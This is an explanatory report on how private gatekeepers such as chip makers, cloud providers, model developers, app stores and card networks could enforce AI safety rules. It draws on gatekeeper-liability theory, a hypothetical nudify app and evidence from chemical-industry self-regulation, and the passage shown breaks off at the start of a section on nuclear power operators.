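# Private Standard-Setters and Platform Gatekeepers as Enforcers of AI Safety Rules

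## Who can refuse service in the AI supply chain

An AI product reaches its users through chip makers, cloud providers, model developers, app stores, and card networks. Each sets terms and can refuse service to customers who break them. Where public law on AI is absent or slow, these companies' decisions determine much of what a developer can do in practice.

A *private standard-setter* is a non-governmental body that writes rules of conduct or technical requirements for others to follow. Apple acts as one when it publishes the guidelines that every app in its App Store must meet. A *gatekeeper* is a private party that can prevent misconduct by withholding its cooperation or service. Apple is also a gatekeeper because it can reject apps. Often, an organization has only one of these roles. For example, a standards committee may write a rule but have no service or cooperation to withhold, and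 a bank may drop a customer for breaking a rule that another body wrote.

The idea of the gatekeeper comes from liability law. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who are not the main wrongdoers but could have stopped the wrong, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the same thinking to companies that carry, host or index other people's material on the internet. Following Kraakman, Zittrain distinguished whistleblowers, who report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, from bouncers, who need very little information to turn away customers on some simple ground, and chaperones, who need to know a great deal about a client to watch and influence what the client does.

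A *chokepoint* is a service that many firms need and few supply, so refusing it to a firm is a serious penalty. The book chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* describes payment companies as chokepoints that can deprive a website of income by ending their service, because Visa, Mastercard and PayPal hold so much of the market that a replacement is hard to find.

### From the chip to the user

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes AI as a stack of four layers, in which applications run on models, models run in cloud data centres, and the data centres run on specialised chips. Model hubs, app stores and card networks stand between the model and the person who uses it.

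A hypothetical example shows what each of them could do. A company of three people makes Larkfoto, a phone app that edits photographs on typed instructions such as "take out the parked car" or "make the dress blue." The company has not added a filter, and users soon find that the app will also make anyone in a picture appear naked. This makes it what the press calls a nudify app, one that uses AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

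**Chips.** Nvidia designs most of the AI processors on the open market, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, so this layer has very few suppliers. A chip maker knows who is buying its chips, how many, and where they will be delivered, but almost nothing about what they will compute. Larkfoto rents its computing from a cloud company, so it does not appear in the chip maker's books. The chip maker could reach the app only by cutting off that cloud company and all its other customers. Refusing to sell chips is therefore suited to blocking whole countries or very large buyers.

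**Cloud.** According to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon held 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each. The three leaders' combined share of 61% was slightly below the 63% reported for a year earlier in *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025). It was the same as in 2023, although quarterly spending rose from $68 billion to $168 billion over those three years.

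These shares cover all kinds of computing. Ramzanali puts the same three companies at about six in ten of the world's AI data centres. That leaves considerable capacity with other providers, and a small customer that loses one host can usually find another. Switching is harder for a large customer. Ramzanali lists fees for moving data out and the slowness of moving large datasets among the things that tie customers to a provider.

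A cloud company sees the account, the payment details, and how many processors the customer uses and for how long, but contracts or encryption hide most of what the customer computes. Ramzanali wants Congress to impose a know-your-customer rule, which would require cloud companies to verify customers' identities and, in some versions, report suspicious use. Under such a rule, the company would verify the identities of Larkfoto's owners but learn nothing about the pictures. It would probably hear about those from a victim or a journalist, and could then suspend the account.

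**The model's developer.** Larkfoto can get its model in two ways, and the choice determines who can monitor the app. If it pays a developer for access, every photograph and instruction goes to the developer's servers, and the edited picture comes back. The developer can therefore see more of what the app does than any other company in the chain, and it can block a single image, one user or the whole app.

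This comes close to the chaperone's role. Zittrain thought that role a poor fit for the operators of early online bulletin boards, who would have had to review everything that passed through their systems and judge whether it was true. A model developer can run an automatic filter over each request, which makes monitoring much cheaper, although the filter will still make mistakes. Only a few companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A much less capable model can edit photographs, however, so if one developer drops Larkfoto, another may well take it on.

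**The model hub.** The other way is to download a model with open weights, whose parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer. Most such models are on a model hub, a site where users upload and download AI models; Hugging Face is the best known. The hub's staff can see the file, its description, the uploader's account and the number of downloads. They can delete the page, but they cannot see what Larkfoto does with its copy or take it back. Zittrain described a similar loss of control in file-sharing, where newer programs had no central service that a court could order to shut down.

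**App stores.** An app reviewer at Apple or Google sees the app as submitted, along with its description, screenshots and, later, user reviews. If the reviewer tests Larkfoto by asking it to remove a parked car from a photo, it will look like a harmless photo editor. If complaints arrive, the store can demand a fix, remove the app or close the company's developer account. Removal or account closure would cost the company most of its access to new phone users.

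Phone sales give a rough idea of how far each store reaches. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) has the following shares by operating system:

| Sales, third quarter of 2026 | Android | Apple iOS | Huawei HarmonyOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| United States | 46% | 54% | – |
| China | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| India | 92% | 8% | – |

The Android column overstates Google's reach, since Android phones in mainland China come without Google's store. Elsewhere, Apple and Google share nearly all of the market. In Britain, 90 to 100% of mobile devices run on one of their platforms, according to findings by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported in The Independent. The CMA (2025) found that people rarely switch between the two, so a business that wants to reach everyone has to use both stores. It also judged AI unlikely to end either company's market power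 within five years.

A US court has begun to loosen Google's hold. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, won an antitrust case against Google. After the two companies withdrew a proposed settlement, Google had to carry rival app stores inside its own US store from 22 July 2026, according to *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026). The rivals also get Google's US catalogue, except for apps whose developers opt out. *Challengers Approach* (Liu and Gedlu, 2026) reports that such stores had started to appear by October. Elsewhere, rival stores can join a voluntary Google registration programme, described in *Google Begins Certifying Registered App Stores For Android* (Slashdot, 2026).

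Third-party app stores could give Larkfoto another way to reach users. Tsai (2026), in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*, quotes a news report that Google will require the US stores to block malware, respect intellectual property and let users update and uninstall apps. The list does not include abusive AI images. However, the economist Nancy Rose, in an analysis for the court that Tsai also quotes, pointed to the long-standing disadvantage of stores that have few users and therefore attract few developers. Rose was assessing the settlement that the companies later dropped, but the new stores start with the same disadvantage.

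**Card networks.** Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks that accept card payments for merchants, and can press a bank to drop a merchant. They see the merchant's name, its line of business, the sums paid and the share of payments that customers dispute, but not the product. Their power over Larkfoto depends on where users subscribe. If users subscribe on Larkfoto's website, the bank has an account that it can close. If they subscribe through Apple's billing inside the app, the card payment goes to Apple, and only Apple can stop the payments to Larkfoto. Consumer spending on generative AI apps in mobile stores rose 108% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower figures that 9to5Mac published.

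Larkfoto can ban a user, but a user with a good graphics card and a downloaded model does not need Larkfoto. After the download, no company in the chain can refuse them service.

Chip makers and card networks have the fewest competitors but know the least about what an AI system is doing, while the developer that sells access knows the most but is easier to replace. App stores come closest to having both few competitors and knowledge of what the system is doing, at least for phone apps. Some companies operate at several layers, such as Google, which designs AI chips, rents out cloud computing, trains models and runs an app store. Ramzanali objects that the parents of the big cloud companies supply, compete with and invest in their own cloud customers, which gives them reasons unrelated to safety for refusing service or continuing it.

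### Certifiers and self-regulatory organizations

Certifiers and accreditation bodies operate outside the supply chain. *Certification* is a third party's statement that a product or organization meets a standard. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that a certifier is competent and independent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not certify or accredit anyone, and it does not let anyone use its logo to advertise a certificate. Accreditation is optional, and a certifier without it may still be reputable. Larkfoto could trade for years without a certificate. Refusing to certify a company harms it only when someone else, such as a large customer, an insurer or a government, requires the certificate.

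A *self-regulatory organization* is a body run or funded by an industry that makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a public agency. American stock exchanges are the standard example. They began as member-owned clubs with private rules, and a 1934 law made them responsible for also enforcing federal securities law under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* calls the arrangement a compromise and quotes John Dickinson, then an assistant secretary of commerce, who argued that past a certain scale direct government regulation becomes so ineffective that it may be worth accepting exchanges that are less diligent than one would wish. Exchanges can expel brokers, so unlike most standard-setters, they have something to withhold.

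### Three kinds of rule

"AI safety" covers rules that differ greatly in how they can be enforced. Some forbid abusive content, such as sexual deepfakes, harassment or fraud. The evidence of a violation is the picture or text itself, and any outsider with the app can produce it in minutes.

Rules against dangerous uses or capabilities are harder to apply. They cover, for example, breaking into computer networks, help with weapons, and access for customers the supplier does not trust. A single request may look innocent, and the danger may show only in a long series of requests or in expert tests of the model.

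Other rules cover developers' own conduct, including how they test a model before release, how they guard its weights and whether they report incidents. The evidence of this conduct lies inside the company, so outsiders depend on what the company discloses. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, similarly described content measures as only one category of industry practice, alongside red-teaming (paying people to attack a model in search of faults) and model cards, which describe how a developer trained a model and made it safe.

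The table below counts removals and refusals of service. Written policies alone do not count.

| Layer | Abusive content | Dangerous uses or capabilities | Developers' own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Little or none | Some, under export law | Little or none |
| Cloud companies | Some | Some, by cutting off customers | Little or none |
| Developers selling access | Yes | Yes | Only over themselves |
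| Model hubs | Yes | Little | Little |
| App stores | Yes | Little | Little |
| Card networks | Yes | Little or none | Little or none |

The nearly empty last column matters most for severe risks. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous as soon as it exists, possibly months before any app built on it reaches an app store. At that stage, only chip makers and cloud companies supply the developer, and cloud companies are becoming harder to distinguish from their customers. Haranas lists Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, among the ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure for the first time. How app stores and card networks handle an app like Larkfoto is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could stop a reckless training run.

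### Where public rules are absent, slow or vague

Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, describes how the United States, the European Union, Britain and Australia have stepped back from binding rules on AI. The Trump administration replaced its predecessor's order on AI risks with one aimed at removing barriers to innovation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with high-risk systems, and by December Australia had set aside its plan for mandatory guardrails. Yoo is largely untroubled by this. According to Yoo, the main use of standards is to let the many firms behind one AI system know which of them does what.

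Larkfoto shows why that is also a safety question. The model's developer may have assumed that whoever built an app would add a filter, while the app's makers may have assumed that the model already had one. If a law requires "reasonable safeguards" from everyone, it remains unclear who must add the filter until a court decides, whereas an app store can assign that responsibility in its guidelines and enforce it the same week.

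Private rules can also change quickly under pressure. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney and other image generators would make fake election pictures despite their makers' policies against election misinformation. Midjourney did worst, and Gupta reports that within days it was blocking fake images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

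The same episode shows that a written policy has little effect until somebody checks compliance. Gupta found that the rules companies set for themselves are similarly loose. One public database contained almost 300 published AI standards, but it was hard to tell which ones the industry had adopted. Meta disclosed the training data of its first LLaMA model in the model card but could leave that information out for LLaMA 2 because no law required it.

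## When refusal changes conduct and when the enforcer is captured

A company checks whether its customers follow the rules only if it has a reason to. The law can supply one by making gatekeepers liable, and Zittrain quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for doing so:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have little or no reason of their own to stop it.
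3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whichever other suppliers they could use.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, since policing duties can sour a gatekeeper's dealings with everyone else.

Larkfoto, the imaginary photo app that will undress anyone in a picture, meets most of these conditions. Its three owners may live abroad or have no money to pay a fine. The app store earns commission from them, so it has a reason to leave them alone, and a reviewer can test the app in minutes. But removing the app may not reliably stop the owners, because they could sell it through a website or a rival store. With a dangerous frontier model, no fine on the developer could match the damage from an attack on a power grid, but detection may cost too much because a cloud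 company sees very little of what its customers compute.

### Reputation and its limits

Gatekeepers would need little legal pressure if fear of losing their reputation kept them honest. *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee, 2019) sets out this argument for auditors. An auditor builds a reputation over decades and many clients, and lends it to each company whose accounts it approves. Losing that reputation would cost far more than one client's fee, so a rational auditor will not approve false accounts. In 1990 the American judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that it would be "irrational" for accountants to join a client's fraud.

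Coffee lists four possible reasons why auditors fail anyway. Audit firms may use audits to win more lucrative consulting work from the same clients. Four firms dominate the market, so each has less need to stand out by catching fraud. Investors may rely more on other information, while executives whose pay depends on the share price press harder for flattering accounts. And a minority of audit firms or partners appear to have been complicit. Coffee takes no position on how much each reason explains. He puts more weight on the fact that auditors serve investors but are hired by managers, who may prefer a perfunctory audit.

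Inspectors in an international forum of audit regulators found deficiencies in 40% of the audits they examined in 2017, down from 47% in 2014. A deficiency is a fault in the auditor's work, not necessarily a missed fraud, so the figures are better evidence of careless auditing than of dishonesty.

In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Partnoy objected to the reputation argument. A reputation is an asset, and owners run assets down when doing so is profitable. Suppose a bank earns a $5 fee for vouching that securities are worth $50 when it knows they are worth $25. Buyers who find out will distrust the bank next time, but the bank still gains if the future fees it loses have a present value below $5.

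According to Partnoy, this is more likely when buyers cannot judge quality even after the purchase, when the gatekeeper expects little future business, or when its staff earn annual bonuses. High interest rates also make it more likely, because they reduce the present value of future losses. The law can also make a bad reputation less damaging to a gatekeeper. If regulations require a gatekeeper's approval, as they long did with credit ratings, clients must buy it even from a firm they do not respect. Partnoy calls this a regulatory licence.

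Partnoy and Coffee came to agree that reputation alone is not enough. Both proposed *strict liability*, under which a gatekeeper pays for a client's fraud even if nobody proves the gatekeeper was at fault. To limit what the gatekeeper pays, Coffee would cap the amount at a multiple of the annual fees the client pays it, while Partnoy would set it as a percentage of the damages the client owes, according to *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004).

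Liability can drive honest clients out of a market, a side effect that Hamdani (2003) examined in *Gatekeeper Liability*. Suppose an app store must pay $100,000 a year for each nudify app it carries. One of its 20 photo apps is a nudify app, but the store cannot tell which, so it charges every photo app another $5,000 a year. A student who earns $3,000 a year from a harmless app withdraws it, while the nudify app's owners pay the charge and stay. Each honest withdrawal raises the charge for those who remain. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) lists Hamdani's three possible outcomes: only honest clients leave, the whole market unravels, or nothing changes. Hamdani weighs this side effect against the benefit that liability also induces gatekeepers to monitor their clients. The side effect is therefore worst where the gatekeeper cannot tell clients apart.

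*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) notes that gatekeepers may also put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. Early internet law rewarded this. Zittrain recounts how a New York court in 1995 treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher, with a publisher's heavier liability, because it screened its users' messages. CompuServe had escaped liability in 1991 because a court believed it could not screen. Congress later overrode the Prodigy ruling.

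### A two-part model

Two inequalities bring these arguments together, one for the gatekeeper and one for its client. All sums are in dollars a year. For the gatekeeper:

- *p* is the chance that the public, a court or a regulator finds out that it served an offending client;
- *L* is what it would then lose in fines, damages and future business;
- *m* is its margin, the profit it makes from the client;
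- *c* is the cost of review for each offender it finds.

A gatekeeper that serves the client without looking can expect *m* − *pL*. One that reviews the client and refuses it earns nothing and has spent *c*. Refusal is the better choice when

*pL* > *m* + *c*

For the client:

- *d* is the chance that the gatekeeper detects a violation and acts on it;
- *V* is the value the client would lose by moving to the next-best supplier that would take it unchanged;
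- *k* is the cost of complying with the rule.

The client complies when

*dV* > *k*

Here is the first inequality with invented numbers. An app store makes $60,000 a year from Larkfoto, a photo app. Reviewing a photo app properly costs $1,000. One photo app in ten is an offender and a review catches half of the offenders, so the store pays for 20 reviews, or $20,000, for each offender it finds. The chance of exposure is 2%, and exposure would cost the store $5 million, so the expected loss is $100,000. That exceeds the $80,000 in lost revenue and review costs, so the store reviews photo apps and removes Larkfoto if a review catches it.

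Small changes reverse the decision. If only one photo app in a hundred were an offender, finding each would take 200 reviews and cost $200,000, and the store would do better not to look. If Larkfoto brought in $600,000 a year, the store would keep it unless the chance of exposure rose above 12.4%. Large clients also attract more attention, which raises *p*, so they are not always treated leniently. The incentive to keep lucrative clients is still worrying, and Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, found a similar pattern in the 1990s. The expected cost to gatekeepers of going along with managers' misbehaviour fell, the benefits rose, and more companies had to restate their earnings.

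Larkfoto earns $400,000 a year through the store and would earn $100,000 from a website alone, so *V* is $300,000. The store catches half of all offenders, so *d* is 0.5 and *dV* is $150,000. A filter would cost $90,000, mostly in lost revenue from subscribers who came for the nude pictures. This is less than *dV*, so Larkfoto adds the filter. If the store had found it cheaper not to look for offenders, *d* would have been close to zero and Larkfoto would have changed nothing, however much it needed the store.

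The model's results are less encouraging for severe risks. Suppose that a cloud company earns $2 billion a year from a frontier developer and would lose $20 billion if it were blamed for a disaster caused by the developer's model. Even if reviews cost nothing, the company would keep the customer unless the yearly chance of such a loss exceeded 10%. The damage to everyone else might be $1 trillion, but the company would not count it when deciding. Liability could make it count some of that damage, but a company cannot pay more than it has, a limit that Partnoy pointed out for gatekeepers as well as their clients.

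### Rival suppliers and leakage

*Leakage* is the share of forbidden activity that continues by moving to a supplier that does not enforce the rule. It depends on the number of such suppliers, which is the only input that varies in the table. The last two columns cover 200 apps like Larkfoto, whose compliance costs are spread evenly from zero to $200,000.

| Rival stores that accept the unfiltered app | Larkfoto's income after removal | *V* | *dV* | Does Larkfoto comply? | Apps that comply, of 200 | Leakage |
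|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | Yes | 150 | 3% |
| 1 | $240,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 | No | 80 | 18% |
| 4 | $360,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | No | 20 | 41% |

With one rival store, for instance, 120 of the 200 apps do not comply. The original store catches 60 of them, and they continue elsewhere at 60% of their former size, equivalent to 36 full-sized apps, or 18% of the total. The other 60, or 30%, stay in the original store undetected. Altogether, 48% of the forbidden activity survives, compared with 16% when there are no rivals and 86% when there are four.

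Rival stores matter only if they are lenient. If ten stores all removed nudify apps, Larkfoto would be as badly off as if there were only one store and it did the same. But a small, unknown store has less to lose (a low *L*) than a famous one, so it may be willing to take clients that the famous one turns away.

Auditing offers some evidence of this sorting. In *Auditors are Known by the Companies They Keep*, Cook, Johnstone and colleagues used 1.2 million employment records from American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Broker-dealers that shared an auditor had very similar records of misconduct by their financial advisers. Misconduct was about half as important as the client's size in explaining who audited whom, and an auditor's history of accepting clients with bad records predicted future misconduct among its clients. These findings fit the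 idea that refused clients end up with tolerant suppliers, but they do not measure leakage, which would require following clients after a refusal.

A client that needs several gatekeepers at once is harder to accommodate. Larkfoto may need a model, a store and a way to take payment, and any one refusal could stop it. If three gatekeepers each have an independent 50% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. If each relaxes because the others are checking, and its chance falls to 20%, the combined chance is 49%, slightly worse than one careful gatekeeper. Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010) criticised earlier work on corporate fraud for assuming a single gatekeeper when lawyers, bankers and accountants work on the same deal and depend on one another.

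### What capture means

So far the gatekeeper has enforced too little because enforcement costs too much. Capture is a different failure, and the classic account of it concerns governments. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. In his account, established firms most want control over who may enter the market, because they would have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer.

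Stigler's main example was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where the railways carried freight over long distances and had less to fear from trucks, and where more of the roads had good surfaces. An official concerned only with road damage would also set higher limits where roads were better, so the pattern reflects both private influence and ordinary public concerns.

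Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket singled out his "as a rule" line as an overclaim. Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more carefully in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, covers both writing and applying rules. It requires that regulation be skewed "consistently or repeatedly", so one bad decision does not qualify.

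Capture needs a wider definition for private enforcers because they have businesses of their own. Here, *capture* means consistently diverting a rule or its enforcement from its stated public purpose towards the interests of the enforcer, the firms it oversees or a government. An app store that misses half of all nudify apps because reviews are expensive is a weak enforcer, but it is captured if it regularly spares the apps that pay it most.

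**Capture by the firms overseen** is easiest when those firms choose and pay the enforcer. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira (2024) studied the outside firms that check whether companies obey the law. The company insiders who hire these checkers do not necessarily want one that stops them from profiting by skirting regulations. Lawsuits seldom correct this, because the checkers are rarely sued even after colossal failures. New AI auditors may be especially easy to capture because, as Langenbucher notes, they have no established reputation to protect.

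An enforcer can be **captured by its own commercial interest**, without any outside influence. *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* describes gatekeepers as parties that usually do not benefit from the misconduct they can prevent. But a store that takes a share of Larkfoto's subscriptions does benefit. If the store also sold its own photo editor, it would gain from calling a competitor's harmless app unsafe.

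**Capture by a government** happens when officials use a private rule for purposes the rule does not state. Regulators often enlist gatekeepers openly, as with a law requiring app stores to remove nudify apps, and that is not capture. If an official threatens a store with an investigation until it removes an app that mocks a minister, and the store cites its harassment rule, the official has begun to use the rule this way, and it becomes capture if it happens repeatedly.

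### Four tests

Motives are hard to observe, but an outsider can often find out who is exempt from a rule, who pays the enforcer, who may appeal, and what prompts enforcement.

| Question | Sign of capture by overseen firms | Sign of capture by commercial interest | Sign of capture by a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt? | Large clients that break the rule | The enforcer's own products and partners | Official users and political allies |
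| Who pays? | The firms under review, which can switch to a milder reviewer | Offenders, through commission, or customers who move to the enforcer's own product | The state, through contracts or favours that depend on the decision |
| Who may appeal? | Large clients with personal contacts | Nobody outside the enforcer | Nobody, because the official's role is secret |
| What prompts enforcement? | Publicity that makes leniency embarrassing | A threat to revenue | An official's displeasure |

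To address the payment problem, Coffee proposed that regulators publish grades for auditors on a fixed curve, and that holders of perhaps 10% of a company's shares be able to nominate a replacement auditor for a vote. Shareholders, whom the audit protects, would then have some say in choosing the auditor.

Whether enforcement follows harm or publicity needs careful judgement, because even an uncaptured gatekeeper will lean towards publicity. In the model, harm matters only as far as it raises *p*, the chance of exposure, or the resulting loss. A gatekeeper may remove an app used to make fake nude images of one film star within a day, but leave up for months another that thousands of teenagers use on their classmates. Publicity is also a poor guide to harm. The law professor Arbel argues that information about reputations is systematically distorted, partly because the people who speak up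 are not typical and partly because they say what is socially acceptable. A useful check is whether the removal followed the first credible complaint or the first news story.

None of these signs proves capture. Large clients may suffer fewer removals because they employ more people to follow the rules. Carpenter and Moss give an example of scholars diagnosing capture too hastily. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come around to the railways' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it contains only a prediction by an interested party. Comparing similar cases would provide better evidence, such as two apps with the same fault, one from a large partner of the store and the other from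 a developer with no ties to it.

### Why concentration has two effects

With few suppliers, *V* is large and clients obey. In the model, this is true of good and bad rules alike. When Larkfoto has no other store to go to, it will obey any rule that costs it less than $150,000 a year. The rule could require a filter against nude images or forbid Larkfoto to tell users about lower prices on its website. If the store could detect every breach, Larkfoto would accept a cost of almost $300,000.

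Mistakes also cost more when the store has no rivals. Suppose the store wrongly removes 20 harmless apps, each with the same income as Larkfoto. With no rival stores, the apps together lose $6 million a year, while the store loses only $1.2 million in margin and so has too little reason to be careful. With four rivals, the apps would lose $800,000.

Concentration can also weaken the gatekeeper's own incentive. Coffee argued, about the four big audit firms, that a firm with few competitors has less to fear from a poor reputation because its clients have nowhere better to go. That lowers *L*. Partnoy saw an opposite effect, because gatekeepers have to be few for each to have enough at stake to be believed. Both effects can occur together. A dominant gatekeeper can pay a heavy penalty but may not expect the market to impose one, which strengthens the case for imposing it by law.

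A government can also pressure two companies more easily than two hundred. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) studied laws that make large firms inspect and punish the businesses they deal with. Van Loo considers these laws promising tools for regulators short of money, but warns that bad design creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

### Notice, reasons, appeal and a voice

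A rule can reduce harm and still be illegitimate. FindLaw's account of self-regulation lists the main objections: private rule-makers answer to no electorate, their rules may affect people outside the group, and the same body may write the rules, interpret them, judge cases and punish offenders. A contract only partly resolves these objections. Larkfoto agreed to the store's terms, but it had little choice because it had no other store to go to, and the people in its pictures did not agree to any terms.

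Four safeguards address this. *Notice* means the enforcer publishes its rule in advance and, where it safely can, warns a client before acting. *Reasons* means it tells the client which rule it applied and on what evidence. *Appeal* means someone who did not make the decision reviews it and can reverse it. *A voice for those affected* means people who bear the consequences can comment on the rule and file a complaint. For a nudify app, those people include its victims as well as its owners. If only developers can appeal, the store will hear far more about wrongful removals than wrongful approvals.

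European law already requires some of this from certain private bodies. Under the AI Act, an organisation with public authority to certify AI systems must give reasons when it withdraws a certificate, and must act proportionately. Langenbucher says these duties are hard to reconcile with treating certification as purely a matter of contract.

The safeguards have drawbacks. Detailed reasons can teach an offender how to avoid detection, and every appeal adds to *c*, which by the first inequality makes a gatekeeper less willing to look at all. Advance notice can be dangerous when a customer is using a model to attack a network and could copy the network's files before losing access. The supplier should then suspend first and hear the customer soon afterwards. Immediate suspension of a nudify app is also easy to defend, because the evidence is plain and each day of delay produces new victims.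 A dispute over whether a developer tested its model adequately is less urgent and harder to judge, so a hearing before refusal is more useful.

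## What earlier private enforcers achieved

AI gatekeepers have enforced rules for only a few years. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, browser makers and credit rating agencies have done so for decades, and researchers have measured some of what they achieved.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. In 1989 the main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

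*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the first decade of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Its six codes prescribed more than 100 management practices rather than specific results. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target and could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. A board member of the trade association that ran the program called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a membership but had never expelled a company for breaking the codes.

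To test whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type, and scored each firm by how far its facilities' emissions were above or below the predictions.

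Members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year against a standard deviation of 0.8 in firms' scores. In absolute terms, non-members' yearly emission cuts grew by about 11 percentage points from 1990, and members' by about 2. Dirtier firms were also more likely to join. A second method, which in effect compared each firm before and after it joined or left, showed no significant effect, but few firms had switched. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

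Firms choose whether to join a self-regulation programme, and those that join may differ from those that don't in ways the data miss. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant under study. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, the company may find membership worthwhile, which brings its Louisiana plant into the programme although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The method works only if cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the others.

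Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so this increase equals about four years of reductions. The estimate depends on the sample and method, however. The working paper, with 2,735 plants, found increases of 7 to 9% in the intensity of air pollution in some specifications and no reliable change in others.

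Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership did reduce accidents, by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members lowered the estimate to 0.66, which still implied savings of $180 million a year. A code that spreads good practice may be enough to reduce accidents but not pollution, because an explosion wrecks a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours.

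The association later replaced self-assessment with outside checks. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, recount that it first tried peer review, in 1996. Two years later a campaign group telephoned member facilities to ask about their safety and environmental policies, and only a quarter were willing and able to share what the programme required them to disclose. From 2005 every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. King credits the research with Lenox with helping to bring about reform, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

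Two studies found that third-party certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Neither result rules out a small benefit, but the auditors were certifying management systems, and a company can have excellent procedures for setting targets and still choose targets that are easy to meet.

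Expulsion may work better. Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes and cleaner firms another. Programmes that had expelled members avoided attracting polluters. With only four programmes, some other difference between them could explain the pattern, and Lenox presents the link to expulsion as speculation. The link does fit the two-part model, in which a penalty that nobody expects has no effect. An expelled chemical company can still make chemicals, which limits what expulsion can achieve.

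### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every American nuclear utility, because one company's accident could close the whole industry. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from this shared risk.

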